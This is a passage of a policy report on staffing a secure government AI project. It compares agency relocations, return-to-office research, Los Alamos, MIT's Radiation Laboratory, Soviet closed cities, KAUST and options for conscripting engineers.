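The destination explains only part of the difference. EMA's staff had 16 months between the choice of Amsterdam and the move, while staff at the two farm research agencies had less than four months between the choice of Kansas City and the date they had to report. Brexit had forced EMA to leave London, so its staff had no reason to think their employer wanted to get rid of them. Many had already moved to London from other EU countries, which suggests they were more willing to move than most people. Many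 elite AI engineers have also changed countries for work.

These rates can't be applied directly to the 756 engineers in the earlier example who could get a clearance. The people in the table already worked for the organisation and would lose their jobs if they refused to move. An OpenAI engineer who turned down a government offer would keep their current job, so refusal should be more common. On the other hand, the civil servants in Washington had chosen jobs there, while a new project would recruit people who knew its location from the start.

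The figures apply more fairly to the engineers who would take the government job if it were in their own city. In the earlier example with a spread of $500,000, they made up 12 percent of the pool, or 90 people. If they responded to a move as EMA's staff did, about 70 would go, enough for a core team of 40, but only about 21 would go if they responded like the land bureau's staff. The earlier example assumed that 52 would go, which looks reasonable for an attractive city but optimistic for a remote site.

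The agencies in Washington eventually filled their jobs because they could hire from a large pool of economists, scientists and administrators. A government AI project that lost most of its chosen engineers would have no similarly large pool to hire from.

### Moves under way since 2025

In September 2025 President Trump announced that US Space Command, which runs military operations in space, would move its headquarters from Colorado Springs to Huntsville, Alabama. The command can order its military staff to move, but its civilian staff can resign instead. Huntsville has a large army base, a NASA centre and many defence contractors, so a civilian engineer who moved there could find another employer without moving again. The move is due to take several years, so the final number of civilians who relocate is not yet known.

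In July 2025 the agriculture department announced another, larger relocation. It plans to cut its Washington-area staff from about 4,600 to no more than 2,000 and send most of the other jobs to five regional hubs, including Kansas City. If 2,600 people had to choose whether to move and a quarter agreed, as in 2019, about 650 would move. Staff have more warning this time, but they also know what happened to the agencies that moved earlier.

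### Technology companies

In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that Apple had told a team of 121 people in San Diego to move to Austin, Texas, or lose their jobs in April. The team checked how well Siri understood people, and many members were expected to refuse. Apple offered $7,000 towards moving, about an eighth of the average moving cost in the New York Fed survey. Apple did not announce how many moved. The team mostly reviewed recordings and did not design models, so its members were far easier to replace than elite engineers.

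Amazon's experience is more relevant to recruitment. In 2025 Business Insider described an internal document in which the company's recruiters listed obstacles to hiring AI specialists. They named Amazon's pay, its reputation for lagging in AI and its policy of assigning staff to particular "hub" offices. Amazon rejected the article's premise. The document did not separate the effect of location from that of pay, but the recruiters were the ones making the offers and hearing the refusals. Amazon's hubs include Seattle and the Washington area, which are much easier to live in than an isolated site.

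Two studies suggest that rules about where people work drive out senior staff in particular. *Return to Office Mandates and Brain Drain* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used more than three million employment histories from 54 large technology and financial firms. After a firm ordered people back to the office, staff turnover rose by about 14 percent on average, with larger increases among women and among senior and skilled employees. Firms also took about 23 percent longer to fill vacancies.

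In *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* (2024), Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright compared Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX with similar companies. After the return to the office, the share of senior employees fell by about 5 percentage points at Microsoft, 4 at Apple and 15 at SpaceX, which had the strictest rule. Microsoft and Apple disputed the findings. The study relies on online career profiles, and other changes at the firms may have contributed to the declines.

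Most of the staff in these studies could comply without moving house, although some had moved away during the pandemic. If a requirement to commute is enough to make senior people leave, a requirement to move to the desert should make more of them leave. But SpaceX still went on to launch more rockets each year than any other company or country after losing senior people.

### Where frontier labs ask people to work

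Frontier labs have location rules too, and they still recruit well. In its 2025 job adverts, OpenAI asked most staff to come in three days a week and offered help with relocation, while Anthropic asked staff to spend at least a quarter of their working time in one of its offices. In February 2025, according to the New York Times, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged staff working on the company's Gemini models to come in every weekday. Anthropic has grown rapidly under its rule, even though many of its jobs are in San Francisco, one of the most expensive cities in the United States.

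Elite AI engineers will therefore move when the job is good enough and the place suits them. San Francisco attracts them with high pay, but also with other work nearby. An engineer who moves there for a job at Anthropic can later join OpenAI or found a startup without moving again. At an isolated site, an engineer who fell out with the project's director would have to move away to find comparable work.

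The labs also open offices where the people they want to hire live. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, opened offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, where its founders had personal ties and expected to find strong recruits. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, from Google DeepMind in Zurich, and announced that it would open an office there. The three had worked together for years and could change employers without leaving the city.

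They joined Meta about six months later. An isolated site might lose fewer engineers to rivals, since recruiters can't casually meet them for coffee, but the engineers would first have to agree to move there.

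## When scientists did move to isolated sites

In early 1943 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer began asking colleagues to move to Los Alamos, a mesa in New Mexico 35 miles by road from Santa Fe, to design the atomic bomb. The historian Robert Seidel writes in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* that Oppenheimer couldn't tell them where they would live or for how long. Many nuclear physicists had already joined other war projects, such as radar development at the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

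Of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit, 15 came. That is a higher share than most of the relocated agencies managed, but it doesn't measure willingness to move very well, because some of the 33 were not free to choose. Ernest Lawrence, for example, would not release Franz Kurie from his laboratory at Berkeley.

Oppenheimer also recruited a whole team that had just lost its project. Robert Wilson's group at Princeton had been working on a way to separate uranium until Lawrence shut the work down, and Wilson recalled that this left them "a research team without a problem". A government AI project could look for similar teams at labs that have just cancelled a model or run out of money.

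### What recruits could learn, and who refused

Oppenheimer could show candidates a letter from Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, and James Conant, its senior scientific adviser. *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) stated that the laboratory would develop "an instrument of war" and that the president had given the larger project the highest priority. It did not mention an atomic bomb, but a nuclear physicist could probably guess. Only scientific staff could learn anything about the nature of the work before joining, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and many found it fascinating.

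Groves wanted the scientists to serve as army officers, and Oppenheimer at first agreed. On January 30, 1943, Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi of the Radiation Laboratory told Oppenheimer that military command would destroy the new laboratory's scientific independence. Groves and Conant then promised that it would stay civilian until at least January 1944, and that nobody hired before then would have to accept a commission. Bacher took the job and handed in a resignation that would take effect if the army took over, which it never did. Oppenheimer had feared that many others would withdraw over military control, a condition unrelated to pay or the desert location.

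Rabi still refused to move and served as a consultant. He thought radar was more urgent, gave the bomb only about an even chance of working, and did not want a weapon of mass destruction to be the culmination of three centuries of physics.

Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, came to Los Alamos but resigned within weeks. He objected to Groves's policy of compartmentalisation, which kept scientists at one site from knowing what those at another were doing. He told Oppenheimer that it meant working "with three hands tied behind your back", as Seidel recounts in *Here's your damned organization chart*. Condon later joined Lawrence's laboratory, according to *Edward Condon*, AIP's summary of an interview with him. Felix Bloch also left Los Alamos, to work on radar.

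The laboratory was isolated partly so that scientists could avoid such restrictions inside it. The official account, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), explains that the scientists wanted to discuss all the work with one another, while the army normally told people only what they needed for their own tasks. The army accepted open discussion inside the fence in return for tighter controls on contact with the outside. Oppenheimer's weekly colloquium gave any scientist who attended regularly a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's progress.

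A government AI project could offer the same bargain. But RAND's strictest rules for protecting ideas could both isolate staff and separate them from one another, a combination that Los Alamos avoided. Open discussion at Los Alamos also meant that spies had more to reveal. Several people there, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, gave secrets to the Soviet Union.

### Pay, housing and family life

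Los Alamos did not pay scientists extra for living there. It paid younger scientists on a government scale based on their degrees and years of experience, and others under a "no loss no gain" rule that matched their previous pay. Professors' salaries normally covered ten months, so they received twelve tenths of their old salary for a full year.

Hawkins and colleagues describe salaries as the laboratory's most serious personnel problem. Men from industry earned more than men from universities, and some technicians without degrees earned more than young physicists, because the laboratory had to pay them the going rate. Salaries above $400 a month, roughly $90,000 a year in today's money, stayed almost frozen until 1945. An elite AI engineer at a frontier lab now earns about 20 times that $90,000.

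Cheap living made up for some of this. Rents rose with salary, according to Edith Truslow's *Manhattan District History* (Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory, 1973), a companion volume on life at the site. Someone earning $400 a month paid $50, an eighth of their pay. The government charged residents only a fifth to a third of what their utilities cost, partly because good housing at a reasonable price helped it recruit.

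Recruits could bring their families, and the government built them a school, a nursery and a hospital. The commanding officer also wanted wives to take jobs, which limited the number of people he had to house. Moving families was easier in 1943 than it would be now, because far fewer recruits had to weigh a partner's career against the move.

Oppenheimer had planned for about 100 scientists, but the working population doubled roughly every nine months. Housing was so short that the laboratory twice had to put staff in a lodge 14 miles away, and it offered machinists a bonus to come without their families. The bonus was a small premium for isolation, but scientists did not receive it.

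Until autumn 1944, staff could not travel beyond the local area or meet outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. They could send letters, which censors read, and make personal calls. By June 1944 the laboratory's telephone bill had reached $745 a day. AI Frontiers therefore exaggerated when it wrote that staff could not communicate with the outside world at all.

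### The people for whom isolation mattered most

Hawkins and colleagues report that technical and administrative staff were the hardest to find, and that isolation and restrictions "weighed heavily" on them. The scientists largely overcame these disadvantages because they were interested in the work and understood its importance. This supports the Harrises' view that the best AI researchers would follow the most important work. It also suggests that a government AI project could have more trouble finding technical and administrative staff than its planners expect.

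The army filled many of the junior posts with soldiers. The average scientific or technical employee was under 30, so most of the men were at risk of the draft. The laboratory got deferments for many of them, but from February 1944 it could not get them for anyone under 22. The army drafted those men and assigned them back to Los Alamos in the Special Engineer Detachment, which also brought in technically trained soldiers from elsewhere. By October 1945 the detachment had 1,823 men. In May of that year, 29 percent of its members had degrees.

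These soldiers did valuable work, but many were unhappy. Married enlisted men could not bring their wives to Los Alamos, or even to Santa Fe, while civilians doing similar work lived with their families. Los Alamos relied on volunteers for its leaders and partly on conscripts for its junior staff.

At the project's other remote sites, large numbers of workers quit even in wartime. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the project's personnel records to show that construction at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, had an average turnover of 20 percent a month. Three workers resigned for every one dismissed, so about 15 percent of the workers resigned each month. Of those who resigned, 13 percent blamed working conditions, 7 percent living conditions and only 2 percent wages.

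Construction workers could easily find other jobs and didn't know what they were building, so their turnover is a poor guide to how scientists would behave. Turnover among plant operators at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, was 6.6 percent a month, and more than 40 percent of those who left had been fired. Few senior scientists left Los Alamos before the war ended.

### A secret laboratory in a city

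MIT's Radiation Laboratory recruited from the same profession in the same years, but its staff lived in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts. It opened in 1940 with 30 physicists and had almost 3,900 people by late 1945, according to AIP.

| | Los Alamos | Radiation Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Planned for about 100 scientists; about 8,200 residents in 1945, including families and soldiers | 30 physicists at first, almost 3,900 staff by 1945 |
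| Location | Fenced army post on a mesa | University campus in a city |
| Secrecy | Censored mail, limits on travel and outside contact | Secret work under a misleading name |
| Recruiting | Began in 1943, when most physicists had war jobs | Began in 1940, before the United States entered the war |

The name "Radiation Laboratory" suggested nuclear physics, which most people in 1940 thought had no military use. Louis Moose joined in May 1941 after his Berkeley professor recruited him, and he remembered the place as informal, according to ETHW's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose*. The Nuclear Museum notes that the laboratory tested early radar sets beside the Charles River, in the middle of a large urban area.

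The laboratory designed almost half of the radar that the Allies deployed in the war, according to MIT News, so secret research on that scale did not require an isolated site. Being in a city also helped the laboratory grow, because new staff could rent rooms in Boston, whereas Los Alamos had to build almost all of its housing.

The comparison doesn't show how many more physicists Oppenheimer would have recruited in a city, because the Radiation Laboratory had a two-year head start and a different task. It also had less to hide, since thousands of soldiers and factory workers had to handle radar sets, while Groves wanted to conceal that the bomb project existed. The weights and methods of a frontier model are more like the bomb than like radar in how much secrecy they need, though thousands of people at AI labs already know that such models exist and roughly how they work.

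### Which conditions still hold

Most recruits to Los Alamos wanted to defeat Germany and feared that German physicists would build the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, left in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb project. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, so people may keep working after their original reason for joining is gone. Some AI engineers, but not all, see competition with China as a comparable emergency. A major war or a catastrophic AI-enabled attack could quickly persuade more of them.

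The largest difference between Los Alamos and a government AI project today is what recruits could do instead. Federal wage controls covered most employers, so nobody could outbid Los Alamos by much, and no company was building atomic bombs. A physicist who turned Oppenheimer down usually stayed on another war project at similar pay, whereas an AI engineer today could refuse a government job and keep building frontier models in San Francisco for several times the salary.

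In 1943, a young physicist who left war research might have been drafted into the infantry, which made a fenced, isolated site like Los Alamos more appealing. That pressure is gone too, because the United States has drafted no one since 1973.

Colleagues could still move together. Oppenheimer brought groups to Los Alamos from Stanford, Purdue, Minnesota and Wisconsin, and several brought their own equipment. An AI team would not need to move heavy equipment, but citizenship rules would now split many teams. Los Alamos was more flexible. Enrico Fermi and Emilio Segrè, both Italians, did not become American citizens until 1944, and by then Segrè was already leading a group there. When official clearance was too slow, the laboratory let staff vouch for one another's loyalty.

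The stay was also short. Little more than two years passed between the laboratory's opening and the first bomb test in July 1945, and many scientists were on leave from universities that would take them back. When the Radiation Laboratory closed that December, most of its staff returned to academia, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A government AI project could offer two-year terms, but it could not promise that the work would be finished by then, because AI development has no obvious end point like a successful bomb test.

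But Los Alamos outlasted the war. The government opened the town's gates in 1957, and the laboratory now employs more than 15,000 people, many of whom commute from Santa Fe and other towns. Scientists will evidently build long careers in a remote place, at least when they can come and go freely and their employer isn't competing with frontier-lab pay.

### Soviet closed cities

The Soviet Union built its counterpart to Los Alamos in 1946 at Sarov, about 230 miles east of Moscow, and removed the town from public maps. Prisoners did much of the construction, and residents needed permission to leave. At Ozersk, the closed city that made plutonium, people could not leave freely, even for holidays, until the mid-1950s.

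Andrei Sakharov, later the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, turned down two invitations to join the bomb project. In 1948 the authorities assigned him to a hydrogen bomb group without asking him, and in 1950 they sent him to Sarov, where he worked for 18 years. He wrote in his memoirs that he had no real choice about joining, but that he chose to work hard because he believed his country needed the weapon.

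The Soviet state also rewarded the people it confined. After the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, leading scientists received money, cars, country houses and free education for their children. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway retells a story that Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief, gave the highest honours to those he would have shot if the test had failed. Ordinary residents of closed cities had better flats and better-stocked shops than most Soviet citizens.

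Nearly everyone stayed in the closed cities while leaving was forbidden, so the years after 1991 are better evidence of whether people wanted to stay. Pay collapsed, and in 1996 the director of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk killed himself, apparently in despair at being unable to pay his staff. Yet only 14 percent of the specialists Valentin Tikhonov surveyed in the nuclear cities said they would like to work abroad, according to his 2001 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Many had spent their whole careers there and had few offers elsewhere. Kate Brown reports in *Plutopia* (2013) that large majorities in Ozersk also wanted to keep the fence around their city, because they associated it with safety and good services.

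A democracy couldn't copy the coercion, and the privileges would not impress an elite AI engineer. Well-stocked shops were a strong attraction in a country with shortages, but engineers in San Francisco already have them.

### KAUST

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) had to recruit people who were free to refuse. It opened in 2009 beside the Red Sea, about 50 miles north of Jeddah, with around 70 professors and an endowment reported at $10 billion or more. The Saudi state oil company built the campus as a town with houses, schools and a clinic. On campus, women could drive and study alongside men, which Saudi rules then prevented elsewhere in the country.

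Professors at KAUST receive housing and several hundred thousand dollars a year in guaranteed research funding. To get that much at most American universities, they would have to spend much of their time applying for grants. Saudi Arabia does not tax their salaries. These terms have attracted some prominent people. Jean-Lou Chameau gave up the presidency of the California Institute of Technology to run KAUST in 2013, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, became head of its AI initiative in 2021 while keeping a role at his institute in Switzerland.

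KAUST does not seem to publish its faculty turnover, so there is little evidence on retention. David Keyes, a supercomputing specialist, came from Columbia University for the opening and has stayed. Chameau left after four years, and the university now has its fourth president. But the faculty has grown to roughly 200, so the university has at least hired more professors than it has lost.

KAUST is better evidence than Los Alamos of how well money can draw scientists to an isolated site in peacetime. It also shows that research funding helps recruitment, which for AI engineers would mainly mean computing power. But KAUST had to beat university salaries, not frontier-lab pay packages, and its professors can publish, travel and work with anyone they like. It shows that scientists will move somewhere remote in exchange for resources, but not that they would also accept a closed site.

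### Compelling engineers to take part

If too few engineers volunteered, a government might try to force them to serve. In the United States, the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that it does not prevent a military draft. Congress could probably conscript AI engineers into the armed forces, but it would need to pass a new law, because the current draft register covers only men aged 18 to 25 and the law doesn't authorize anyone to call them up.

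The Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft, has a model for drafting people by skill. Since the late 1980s it has kept a plan for conscripting doctors, nurses and other health workers, which it could use only if Congress approved. Drafted engineers would receive military pay, which is about a tenth or less of what many of them earn. A draft could also include permanent residents, who could not get the clearances that most of the work would require.

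Forcing people to work as civilians would be harder. Roosevelt asked Congress for that power in 1944 and never got it. Britain did direct civilian labour, and sent almost 50,000 young conscripts to the coal mines instead of the army. The Defense Production Act, the main American law for steering industry in an emergency, lets the president give government orders priority over private ones, but it excludes contracts of employment. It also forbids wage controls without further approval from Congress.

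The government could instead try to stop rivals from hiring the engineers. During the Second World War, workers in essential American industries generally needed official permission to change jobs. Today California law voids almost all agreements that keep employees from joining a competitor. The Justice Department sued Apple, Google and other companies in 2010 for secretly agreeing not to recruit one another's staff, and four of them later paid engineers $415 million to settle a related claim. Congress could override state law and make an exception for a national project, but engineers would probably challenge it in court.

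Restricting the work would be more practical than restricting the workers. In 1946 Congress gave the government control of all fissionable material, so an American who wanted to design atomic bombs had only one possible employer. A law that allowed only a national project to train the largest AI models would similarly limit engineers' alternatives without requiring anyone to join. The labs' owners would fight it and demand compensation. A president who tried to do this without Congress would also face a 1952 precedent, in which the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without congressional authority.

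Such a law would not stop engineers from leaving for London, Paris or Beijing, but the American government has some power to restrict such moves. In October 2022 it barred American citizens and permanent residents without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and many left their jobs at Chinese companies within weeks. China is stricter with some of its own engineers. In 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. But the United States could hardly prevent a French or Indian engineer from going home, and tight restrictions would discourage others from coming.

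Compulsion also works badly for research because managers can't easily tell whether someone is doing their best. The physicist Lev Landau did calculations for the Soviet bomb largely to protect himself, having already spent a year in prison. He did the tasks he was given well but tried not to take on more, and he quit after Stalin died in 1953. An engineer with a promising idea for training a model could keep quiet about it, and no supervisor would know. One who resented being there enough might leak secrets that the project had given them access to.
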